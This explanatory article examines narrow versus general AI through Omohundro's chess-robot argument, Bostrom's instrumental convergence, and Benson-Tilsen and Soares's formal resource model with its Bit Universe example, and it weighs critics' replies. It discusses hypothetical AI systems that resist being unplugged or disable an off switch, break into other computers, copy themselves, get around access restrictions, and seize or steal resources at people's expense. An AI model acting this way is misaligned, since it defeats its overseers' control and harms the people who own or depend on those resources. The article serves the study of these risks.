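# Narrow and General AI, and Why Acquiring Outside Resources Is Treated as the Key Step Toward Danger

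## What narrow, general, objective and resource mean

A narrow AI system is competent at one task or a few related ones, such as playing chess or predicting how proteins fold. A general AI system can perform, or learn to perform, tasks across many unrelated domains. Researchers call the human-level version artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The standard example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats it as the best illustration of the older, specialised approach to AI, and describes a clear trend since then toward general-purpose systems.

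The distinction matters to AI safety because of an argument about resources. A system that maximises chess wins might win more often with more computing power than its operators gave it, and extra resources might likewise help with almost any other objective. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this point with an imagined chess-playing robot. Some writers conclude that even harmless objectives can lead to dangerous behaviour. Critics reply that a chess program cannot conceive of a step outside chess, let alone carry one out. The two sides disagree partly because they apply the word "narrow" to different things.

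### The parts of a chess engine

A chess engine is a program that picks moves. Its objective is the quantity its designers build or train it to maximize, in this case games won. Its action space is the set of all actions it can select, which here are the legal moves (twenty at the start of a game). Its policy is the rule it uses to choose among them in each situation. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) treats an agent simply as such a rule, written π, which takes the history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.

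To choose good moves, an engine needs a world model, an internal representation of how things behave that lets it predict where a move leads. In a classical chess engine, this model consists of the rules of chess in code and a formula that scores positions. The engine generates its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those, and so on down to some depth. It scores the final positions and works backward, assuming the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the engine, then plays the move whose worst case is best. Legg and Hutter remark that chess reduces largely to this kind of brute-force search, so a faster machine, which can search deeper in the same time, usually plays better. The model represents squares, pieces and turns, but not the machine the engine runs on, including its processor and power supply.

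The sandbox is the set of inputs, tools and computing resources that the operators intend a system to stay within. For an engine, it might be one process on one server that receives positions and returns moves. The sandbox resembles what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call a simulated environment, which is a strictly defined space that has controlled boundaries and that operators can often reset.

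Outside resources are computing power, money, data, access or human help beyond what the system was given. For a chess-playing system, these could include rented processors, a login for somebody else's server, a file of the opponent's prepared openings, or a grandmaster on the telephone. Whether a resource is outside depends on what was provided, not on the kind of resource. Processors that the operator installs before the game are inside the sandbox, while identical ones in the next rack, reserved for another customer, are outside it. A system can also get outside resources without a breach, by asking for them and having somebody agree.

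### What makes a system general

Legg and Hutter's definition is the most abstract in wide use. They begin with the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment, and turn it into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), taken over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score. An environment, μ, is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a series of predictions to make. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit, so an environment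 that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. Σ means adding up the weighted rewards from all the environments in E.

Chess is one environment in this infinite collection. Deep Blue's expected reward there is very high, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else, so its total is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have tended to bring reward after each observation, takes the best-looking action 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. That program would be hopeless at chess, but it would pick up simple regularities in a great many other environments.

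Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program computes K for every input. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the idea of judging decisions across many environments but rejects that justification.

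Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to counting performance at all. Designers can buy skill at a known task, he argues, either by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. In outline, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

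Priors are the relevant information built into the system at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked perfectly in training. A learner scores well if it handles high generalisation difficulty with few priors and little experience.

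Chess is a central example in Chollet's argument. Psychologists and computer scientists in the 1970s expected that a champion program would need planning, learning and much else that human players use, but Deep Blue relied on tree search instead. A person who plays brilliantly must have learned to, and so has shown an ability to learn other things. But when a program's skill came from its engineers, its playing strength is not evidence of what else it might work out.

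Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) measure breadth separately from performance in *Position*, usually cited as "Levels of AGI". The rows of their grid rank performance, meaning how a system compares with people at a task, from no AI to superhuman. The two columns divide systems by generality, which they define as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). In the version of the grid reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), Deep Blue is in the narrow column at the "virtuoso" level, and the chess engine Stockfish is one row higher, at superhuman. Because generality depends on the threshold, a system can be general at a low standard and narrow at a high one. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh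 and Gabriel criticise the grid for treating generality as either-or and propose five degrees.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead use a fixed standard, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5's results were very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also argues that existing efforts, including this one, miss part of the breadth of human cognition.

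An ordinary chess engine falls far short of all four definitions. The definitions are less helpful on the question of resources, because each was designed to grade competence. Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's internal workings, so a high score does not reveal what the agent models. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out a system's "actuators", and therefore most of what it is in a position to do. Chollet's definition, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, applies whether or not a system sets its own goals.

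### Four things that can be narrow

It helps to ask separately about the objective, the model, the actions and the learning.

An objective is narrow if it concerns one kind of result, such as checkmate. The objective alone does not limit the means of achieving it. A professional chess player who cares only about winning still hires coaches and buys computers.

A system's world model is narrow if it covers a single domain. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, emphasizes this kind of narrowness. It compares narrow AIs to bees, which can make hives, and beavers, which can make dams, though neither could study the other's work and design a better dam with honeycomb in it. Similarly, a game-playing program has no means of learning about the Internet or about why more computers would improve its play. Such a program lacks strategic awareness,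 a world model that includes facts like "I run on computing hardware". The comparison fits chess engines well but is a poor fit for modern language models, whose training text is full of explanations of hardware and networks.

What a system can do is narrow if its action space is small or its actions have little effect. This range of action can be much narrower or broader than what the system models. A weather model represents the whole atmosphere but can only print forecasts, while a ten-line script with an administrator's password can erase a company's servers without representing anything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the related point that the same model underlying an AI agent can have a hugely different profile depending on the tools developers attach to it and the environment they put it in.

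Finally, learning is narrow if new experience can improve the system only at the task it already has. Legg and Hutter observe that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it. Chollet distinguishes the "skill program", which is the frozen player, from the system that produced it. A training method may be able to master several board games and still produce players that cannot learn.

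### Three chess players

Three systems with the same task show how far these can vary.

The ordinary engine searches positions, returns a move, and is narrow in all four senses. Newer engines that learned by playing against themselves are narrow too, because once trained they only select legal moves.

The engine with a request action is the same program, except that on its turn it may send a signal before it moves, and the server then assigns it more processors for the rest of the game, if any are free. Suppose also that training adjusts its policy according to the results of its games, so it can come to send the signal more or less often. Its model still contains only chess. In Legg and Hutter's formalism an action is a symbol from a finite list, so the signal adds one symbol to the list and no description of hardware. The engine's surroundings change more than its program does. If a human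 operator has to approve each request, the engine has moved from what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a simulated environment into a mediated one, where a system affects the outside world through people. On their efficacy scale, which runs from 0 to 5, this raises an agent of limited impact from 1 to 2.

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce more text. It becomes an agent when developers let it take actions over many steps. The agent in this example has a computer terminal, where it can type commands, and an instruction to win a game against a chess engine. Its objective comes from that instruction, as nobody trained the model to maximise chess wins. Legg and Hutter considered conveying goals in language but set the idea aside, because in 2007 they could not assume that a machine would understand. The agent's action space is every command the terminal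 accepts, which includes reading and changing files and, if the network connection is open, contacting other machines. The agent can use what it learns during the task, but the model itself usually stays fixed, as GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage suggests. Without help, the agent may well play worse chess than the ordinary engine.

| | Ordinary engine | Engine with a request action | Language-model agent |
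|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Narrow: win at chess | Narrow: win at chess | Narrow, by instruction: win at chess |
| What it models | Chess positions | Chess positions | Chess, computers, people and much else |
| What it can do | Legal moves | Legal moves and one request | Any command the terminal accepts |
| What it can learn | Nothing during play; chess in training, if it trains at all | Chess, and when the request tends to precede a win | Many subjects within a task; little that lasts |

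All three could start on the same server with the same number of processors, and each might win more games if it had more of them. Only the language-model agent has a model that could represent this fact. The ordinary engine is the only one of the three with no action that could make use of it. Which of them, if any, would seek resources beyond its sandbox?

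## The argument that almost any objective gives a reason to acquire resources

Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently powerful system would try to acquire resources, whatever its task. He opened his paper on the "basic AI drives" (2008) by asking whether a chess-playing robot could do any harm, and replied that it would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. In the lecture version, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said more bluntly that the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

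Omohundro (2013) restates the argument in *Rational agents have universal drives* and describes what the robot could do with more resources. He gives the robot a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Here the number rises with every game the robot wins against a good player. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Omohundro argues that it will therefore form subgoals of getting both, and that those subgoals motivate breaking into computers and robbing banks. Acquiring a resource early also helps, because the robot can use it for longer and rivals cannot use it in the meantime. If someone else already holds the resource, the ways he lists to get it include trade, manipulation, theft and murder, and a utility function that counts only chess wins does not penalize any of them.

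Omohundro uses chess only to illustrate a broader point. In the lecture, he names the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and claims that more of them would help with almost any goal. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had already imagined a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. He suggested that it might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for proofs faster, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recount in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Although the conjecture has nothing to do with matter or territory, the machine would need both for the hardware that runs its search.

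The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, instrumental convergence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that achieving them would make an agent more likely to succeed at many different final goals in many different situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His examples are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Without that thesis, one might hope that a chess system would abandon the goal of winning at chess as it became more intelligent, before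 it became dangerous.

Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence, an agent far more capable than any human, would have reason to acquire more than a modest amount of resources. People accumulate wealth partly to gain status and friends, a motive that a machine without rivals would lack. But he reasons that an agent with mature technology could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, including faster thinking, backup copies and defences. Acquiring them would also take little effort, since launching one self-reproducing space probe could begin the settlement of much of the universe. Even an agent whose final goal concerned only its home planet could use distant resources to calculate better plans for that planet and to guard it. Bostrom allows that agents without such technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort.

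### The premises

These versions share a structure, which can be set out as five premises:

1. A system selects, from the courses of action open to it, the one it predicts will score highest on its objective.
2. For almost any objective, more computing power, money, information or other resources would make a higher score possible.
3. *The system can represent resources outside its sandbox and ways of getting them, and its actions can reach them.*
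4. At least one course of action that acquires such resources scores higher, after all costs, than every course that does not.
5. The objective gives little or no weight to the people who own or depend on those resources.

If the first four hold and the system predicts accurately, it acquires outside resources. This could be dangerous because, if the fifth also holds, the system has no reason to avoid harming people in the process unless harming them would lower its score.

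Omohundro defends premise 1 with a result from economics. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel and time without ending up better off. The expected utility theorem, as Omohundro presents it, implies that any agent is open to losses of this kind unless it behaves as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to outcomes. He argues that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for such weaknesses and remove them, and so would come closer to satisfying premise 1. A classical chess engine does not rewrite itself, but it satisfies the premise within chess because its programmers built it to pick the move with the best score.

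Only premise 3 assumes contact with the outside world, and it gets the least defence. Omohundro's lecture defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal "by taking actions in the world", so his robot has access from the start. He expects such a machine to treat barriers as problems to solve. If an operating system denied it access to its own code, for example, he thinks a truly intelligent machine would find some way around the restriction. Bostrom notes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would be instrumentally useful, so he writes mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence. Both men can reasonably assume premise 3 for the machines they have in mind, but an ordinary chess engine, which searches only among chess moves, need not satisfy it. A sceptical blog post, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), nevertheless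 summarises Omohundro's paper as a claim about AIs of the kind that already exist.

### "We did not program it to want resources"

Proponents argue that Omohundro's chess robot could seek resources without any code about money, although people often dismiss the story because the robot has no such code. Suppose a system compares courses of action by how many of the next hundred games it predicts it will win. It predicts 60 wins if it plays on its present server and 70 if it rents more processors first. It chooses to rent them by the same comparison that leads it to move a rook instead of a bishop, so it doesn't need a separate goal of acquiring processors.

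An article in Scientific American makes this reply about self-preservation, using a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch. This incentive follows from the purpose humans gave the robot. They did not add it separately, and it is not innate. The same reasoning applies to resources wherever more of them would help with the task.

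For the same reason, Bostrom dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an urge. Most people in modern societies file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims, but nobody would say they have a tax-return drive. Omohundro means something similar by the word, defining drives as tendencies that systems act on unless something explicitly counteracts them. On this view, leaving greed out of a program does not stop it from acquiring resources. Designers have to add something that does, such as a penalty for taking what belongs to others.

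The reply explains well where a motive for resources could come from. It also assumes that "rent more processors" is one of the actions the system compares. For the coffee robot, this means it must know it has an off switch.

### What more options guarantee

Premise 2 has a simple mathematical core. Let Π₁ and Π₂ be two sets of policies, and let V(π) be the score that policy π can expect on the objective. If every policy in Π₁ is also in Π₂, and nothing else changes, then

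max V(π) over Π₂ ≥ max V(π) over Π₁

The proof is that the best policy in Π₁ is also in Π₂, so the best score in Π₂ cannot be lower. For example, the engine with a request action can signal the server for more processors. Let Π₁ contain all its policies that never send the signal, and let Π₂ contain all its policies. Suppose the best policy in Π₁ wins 60 games in a hundred. If the best signalling policy wins 70, the maximum for Π₂ is 70. If the best signalling policy wins only 55, the maximum for Π₂ is still 60, because the engine can choose not to signal.

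The argument sounds general because the inequality holds for every objective. But the inequality is much weaker than the claim that the system will acquire resources.

The two sides of the inequality can be equal, so the gain can be zero. For example, a program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly gains nothing from a second processor. The inequality also compares the best policies in the two sets, but a real program uses whatever policy its search or training finds. A larger set can be harder to search, so the program may do worse with it.

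The condition that nothing else changes is also strong. The inequality compares having extra options with not having them, and leaves out what it takes to get them. Acquiring them could take time and money, and operators might notice and shut the system down.

The ordinary chess engine shows another gap in the argument. Let Π₁ now be all the policies for playing chess that the engine could compute in the time allowed on its present server, and Π₂ all those it could compute on a faster one. The best policy in Π₂ is at least as good as the best in Π₁, so the engine's owners have a reason to buy the faster server. The engine cannot act on that reason, because every policy in Π₁ consists of legal chess moves, and no legal chess move transfers the engine to another server.

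Omohundro's wording shifts between the weaker claim and the stronger one. In the lecture he says that the robot will try to steal resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says only that if your goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, you should try to get more. This weaker claim, about what a system has reason to do, is close to self-evident. He adds that the logic fails for a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, and that it applies equally to companies, committees and bacteria.

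Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources could become useful to a system that does not value them for their own sake, depending on the system and its constraints. They add that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

The inequality also leaves open how many objectives benefit from extra options. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved a theorem on this question. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines agents whose desires are picked at random. He finds that rational choice is then biased toward, among other things, choices that leave less to chance and keeping one's desires unchanged.

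### A formal model of resources

The inequality leaves out how an agent gets resources and where they come from. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, built a model that includes both. They wanted to turn what they call purely philosophical arguments into theorems. They say the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's reasoning obvious.

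The model divides the universe into regions. At each time step, every region is in some state, and the agent chooses one action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the action the agent takes there.

The agent also has a pool of resources. At each step it can assign parts of the pool to different regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has assigned there. Actions can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The pool for the next step consists of what comes back from the regions and what the agent did not assign. "Resource" is defined broadly enough to include a technique for turning sunlight into electricity, because having the technique makes new actions possible.

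A strategy specifies the agent's actions and its assignment of resources at every step until it halts. It is feasible if it obeys the rules of every region and never uses a resource the agent lacks. The agent's utility is the sum of one number for each region, which depends on that region's final state. The agent carries out a feasible strategy with the highest utility.

An agent is indifferent to a region if the region adds the same amount to the agent's total utility whatever state it ends up in. To determine whether the agent will leave such a region alone, Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a null action as one that produces no new resources. Taking resources from a region therefore requires a non-null action.

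They then define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for a single region in which every action returns at least the resources it used and at least one action produces something new. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. Their example of a cheap lunch is a solar panel, which takes energy to make and later returns it. The formal definition is narrower than this example because it requires every step to return what it used. Taken literally, it excludes a panel that takes a year to return the energy used to make it. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it borrows only resources that those plans leave unused.

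The results build on one another:

- Lemma 1 starts from a feasible strategy that takes nothing from some region. If the agent swaps in a compatible cheap lunch there, the new strategy is also feasible, and it scores the same if the agent is indifferent to the region. The reason is that the pool never becomes smaller than before, so all the plans for other regions still work.
- Theorem 1 follows directly. If an optimal strategy has a compatible cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent, then at least one optimal strategy takes something from that region. This could be a tie, in which another optimal strategy leaves the region alone.
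- Theorem 2 removes the tie. Let u be the best score the agent can reach in the other regions without any resources from this one. If a compatible cheap lunch here supplies what the agent needs for a plan elsewhere that scores more than u, then every optimal strategy takes something from this region.
- Theorem 3 covers an agent that is not quite indifferent. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds if the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference that the state of this region could make to the agent's utility.

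The argument depends mainly on Theorem 2, whose proof compares the total scores of two strategies. A strategy that takes nothing from the region scores at most u elsewhere, plus a fixed amount for the region itself. The strategy with the cheap lunch scores the same fixed amount for the region but more than u elsewhere, so the first strategy cannot be optimal.

### A worked case with six cells

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one cell containing 0 or 1 in each region, which permanently turns the cell into X and yields one unit of energy. The agent can also use a unit of energy to flip a cell from 0 to 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

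In a simple example, an agent acts in a world with two regions of three cells each. Region A starts as 0 0 0, and the agent gets one point for each 1 there. Region H, where people live, starts as 1 0 1, and the agent is indifferent to it. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves H alone, it has to get its energy from A. It burns one cell of A and uses the unit of energy to flip another. Burning the one remaining 0 would leave nothing to flip, so the final score is 1.

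If the agent strips H, it burns a cell of H at each of the first three steps and flips a cell of A at steps two, three and four. A ends as 1 1 1 and H as X X X, for a score of 3. Burning only one or two cells of H allows a score of at most 2, so the best strategy destroys all of H. This illustrates Theorem 2. Burning needs no resources, so it is a free lunch, and it provides the resources for a plan that scores 3, when the agent could score only 1 without it.

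Giving H some weight changes what the agent does there, but does not make it leave H alone:

| Points for each 1 in H | H at the end | 1s in A at the end | Best score | Best score with H untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X X X | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 X 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

At 0.75 points, the agent keeps the two 1s in H and burns the 0 for energy. At 2 points, it burns two cells of A and spends one of the units to turn the 0 in H into a 1. The people's arrangement, 1 0 1, does not survive in any row. The middle row also shows that the condition in Theorem 3 is sufficient but not necessary. The state of H can make a difference of up to 2.25 points there, more than the 2 points the agent could gain in A, so the theorem does not apply, but the agent still takes from H.

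Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that in this toy world the agent does not leave H alone, whatever its values. This conclusion depends on the toy world allowing only preferences for more 1s. Their general model allows other values. Suppose the arrangement 1 0 1 in H were worth 10 points and every other arrangement nothing. By disturbing H, the agent could gain at most 2 points in A but would lose 10, so it would leave H as it was. The model therefore supports a warning about objectives that leave out what people value, which is the part of the problem premise 5 describes, but it does not show that every possible objective leads to plunder.

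Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer writers who expect powerful machines to be harmless. One of them, Frank Tipler, argued that resources are so abundant that such machines would leave humanity alone. In the model, abundance elsewhere doesn't protect humanity, because the agent takes resources from every region where doing so yields more than it uses. A defender of Tipler's view would have to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, given that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

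Other critics, including Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, had argued that intelligent systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. The model's agent trades only as long as trade brings in more resources than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this incentive to trade could protect people from a machine roughly as powerful as humanity, but not from a much stronger one.

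### What the model assumes

The agent in the model picks the best of all feasible strategies, so if some sequence of its actions leads to a resource, the agent knows about it. Premise 3 is therefore built into the model for every route that exists. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes the agent more or less omniscient, even about the laws of physics, whereas real programs have to rely on approximations and rules of thumb. They expect that a sufficiently powerful program of that kind would very probably strip the same regions if it could work out how, but they say they cannot determine from the model when a limited agent would start to behave this way.

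The regions are independent except that they share a pool of resources, and the agent's utility is a simple sum over regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that this is not entirely realistic, since physical effects spread between regions. In the model, for instance, burning the cells of H cannot send smoke into A. Nothing in the model happens by chance, and only the final state counts, so a long detour to collect resources has no downside for the agent unless it uses resources up.

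The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, and none of the regions contains its processor. This matters for the chess robot, because the resource it lacks is computing power. An agent that already knows the best strategy has no use for a faster processor. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent computing power only crudely, for example by letting the agent act once every hundred turns until it acquires a certain resource. They suggest that a model of limited agents might reveal an incentive to acquire computing power that their own model does not capture. The theorems therefore do not directly cover Omohundro's original reason for the robot to break into other computers, which is that more computation would improve its chess.

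With that crude representation, the model gives different results for the three chess players. No sequence of legal chess moves produces a processor, so the ordinary engine has no cheap lunch and the theorems do not apply to it. The engine with a request action can bring in free processors with a single signal. If those processors win games it would otherwise lose, every optimal strategy sends the signal. The language-model agent may also be able to get outside resources through its terminal. But the theorems describe the best feasible strategy, and the engine with a request action still has a model that contains only chess.

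## The objection that a narrow system cannot look outside its domain

Critics of Omohundro's chess robot can grant that more computing power would win it more games, but they deny that a chess program could do anything to get it. A forceful version of this objection appeared in 2018 in an unsigned essay on the blog of Responsible Intelligent Systems (REINS), a research project at Utrecht University. According to REINS's *Responsible Intelligent Systems*, Jan Broersen led the project, which studied who bears responsibility when machines such as self-driving cars go wrong. In a closing summary, published by the European Commission's research database as CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the team calls warnings of an AI takeover groundless. The danger they see is that people overestimate machines and give them responsibilities the machines cannot handle.

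### Goals inside a search space

A search space is the set of possibilities that a program looks through. The Utrecht essay argues that the designers of a chess program choose both the search space, which is the game of chess, and the procedure for searching it. The procedure may use hand-written rules, neural networks or simulated evolution, but in each case it is only a way of finding good strategies within chess.

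The essay holds that, strictly speaking, only the program's designers have goals, and the program has none. But it is willing to adopt the "intentional stance", which means describing a system as if it had beliefs and goals because the description is useful. Even then, the program's goal has meaning only relative to the search space in which the designers defined it, so extra computing power cannot, "by definition", lead the program to pursue that goal somewhere else.

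The point is easy to put in symbols. In a position s, a classical engine plays

m* = argmax v_d(s, m), taken over every move m in L(s)

L(s) is the set of legal moves in s, and v_d(s, m) is the score the engine gives move m after searching d moves ahead. "Argmax" means the move with the highest score. A faster machine allows a larger d. The table shows invented scores for three legal moves, where −50 means a forced loss.

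| Legal move | Score when searching 1 move ahead | Score when searching 8 moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the queen | +9 | −50 |
| Advance a pawn | +1 | +1 |
| Move the rook | 0 | +4 |

The deeper search reverses the ranking because it reveals that the queen was bait, but it adds no rows to the table. With unlimited computing power, the engine could search every possible game to its end and play perfectly, but L(s) would still contain only legal moves. Renting a processor does not appear in the table, even as the lowest-ranked option.

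So the essay is right about the ordinary chess engine, but it mixes a claim about options with a claim about meaning, and only the claim about options holds up. The scoring formula v_d does apply only to chess moves. But the objective is games won, which anyone can count and which can depend on things outside chess. An operator can run the same engine on two servers and find that it wins more games on the faster one. If the engine has a request action, a signal that brings it more processors, then it is meaningful to ask how many games it wins when it sends the signal. The ordinary engine is confined to chess because its list of options contains only chess moves and its formula scores nothing else, not because of what winning means.

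### Programs that learned to play

*Chess bots do not have goals*, an online post, argues that this reasoning applies even to a program that learned chess by being rewarded for winning. Once training ends, the program receives no reward for a win. It does not know that the boards it receives come from the same game, it does not object when its opponent makes an illegal move, and it never looks for more games to win.

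The post explains this with utility functions. Many utility functions look like "trying to win" when the only choices are chess moves, but few of them still look like it in the wider world. Suppose one function ranks moves by the chance of winning and also puts a high value on seizing computers, while another ranks moves the same way but puts no value on computers. In training on chess positions, both would produce the same moves and earn the same reward, so training would not favour the one that Omohundro fears. If anything, training would disfavour it, because any part of the network that deals with the outside world is not helping with chess.

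This improves on the argument from definitions because it explains why training would not produce the dangerous kind of player. The explanation no longer applies once the reward depends on something outside chess, as it does when the engine with a request action is trained.

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Benson-Tilsen and Soares developed their model of resources, replied to the post. The commenter had never heard anyone there claim that enough optimisation would make a chess program dangerous, but thought such a program was safe for a different reason. Its action space is so small that engineers can list every output in advance and check whether any could do serious harm.

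A chess engine can name a move by the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. That gives at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 pairs, plus a choice of piece when a pawn reaches the last rank, so one person could read the whole list. A terminal command made of just twenty lower-case letters has 26²⁰ possible forms, or about 2 × 10²⁸. But a short list is safe only if somebody knows what each item sets off. A chess engine that can also send a request to a server has just one more output than an ordinary engine, and what that output can do depends entirely on the server.

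The post's author proposed that the deciding factor is how narrow the training is, and was not persuaded that it is the number of outputs. On this view, a language model trained to play chess could become good at it without acquiring any desire to win, because training would not have rewarded that desire. The two writers therefore agree about chess engines but could disagree about a language-model agent at a terminal. Experiments can test whether such agents do go outside the game.

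### Did Omohundro mean chess programs?

Readers of Omohundro's paper argued over the same case in an online discussion. One participant called his argument simply false for chess programs. The participant said that these programs play better than any human and have a simple goal, yet show none of the behaviour Omohundro describes and would not show it even with infinite computing power.

Another participant agreed that the programs lack the "cognitive scope" to acquire unusual resources or copy themselves, but thought a general system with the goal of playing chess might well do such things. The goal is the same in both cases, so the difference would lie in the architecture. The more flexible a system is, and the more of the world it can sense, the more likely it is to reach its goal in a way nobody intended. This participant was still less worried than Omohundro, because a general learner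 might not develop far if it only ever perceived chess positions.

A defender of Omohundro replied that Omohundro was writing about very intelligent systems. Many definitions of intelligence require generality, and by those definitions a chess program has little intelligence. The defender admitted that the paper's opening handles this badly, but considered the idea sound if "sufficiently powerful" implies general intelligence.

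In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) attributes the drives to "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". The
 words "sufficiently advanced" may well exclude an ordinary chess engine, but "of any design" is harder to reconcile with the view that architecture makes the difference.

He also claims that goal-seeking systems will have a drive to model their own operation. If chess engines had this drive, the objection would fail, because an engine would try to acquire the knowledge it lacks. But a program can model itself only if it can build models, and a chess engine can only select moves. The drive therefore depends on the flexibility that the critics say is missing.

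The charitable reading therefore saves the argument by restricting it to general systems. The chess robot is a general system whose objective is chess. Worrying about such a system is reasonable, but the argument gives no reason to worry about the chess program on a phone.

One participant suggested that if a superintelligent chess program existed, people would probably end up freeing it from its chess universe as they looked for other uses for its power. In the symbols above, they would replace L(s) with a larger set. The search-space objection concerns only what a program does with the set it has, so it does not address an operator who enlarges that set. If people expect too much of machines, as the Utrecht team worries, they are more likely to do this. But people would then be taking the decisive step, so the possibility does not support Omohundro's claim that the behaviour comes from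 the nature of goal-driven systems.

### Does a wider search space beg the question?

The Utrecht essay anticipates the reply that some programs search a space wider than chess. Its author says that this reply assumes what it is supposed to prove. If a chess program's tactics include actions beyond the game, the author writes, we can expect it to find the tactics that Omohundro describes. For example, someone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

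The charge fails logically because the argument's assumption does not contain its conclusion. Omohundro assumes that the system can choose outside actions as well as legal moves, and concludes that an outside action will often win the most games. The engine with a request action has an outside action available, but would use it only if doing so won more games.

The essay concedes more than it has to. Its author could have said that a program with a wide action space might still find outside resources not worth the effort or risk. Instead, the author grants that the program will find Omohundro's tactics, and he or she objects only that nobody should be surprised. But a danger that experts can foresee is still a danger. The drone story is about who deserves the blame, and settling that does not make the drone's opponent any safer.

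The objection is still partly right. Omohundro's opening is striking because it contrasts a harmless game with a ruthless player, but the contrast depends on the reader not noticing that the robot already has access to other machines, money and people. The story is less startling once that access is stated, because it is about an agent with broad powers and an objective that takes no account of people.

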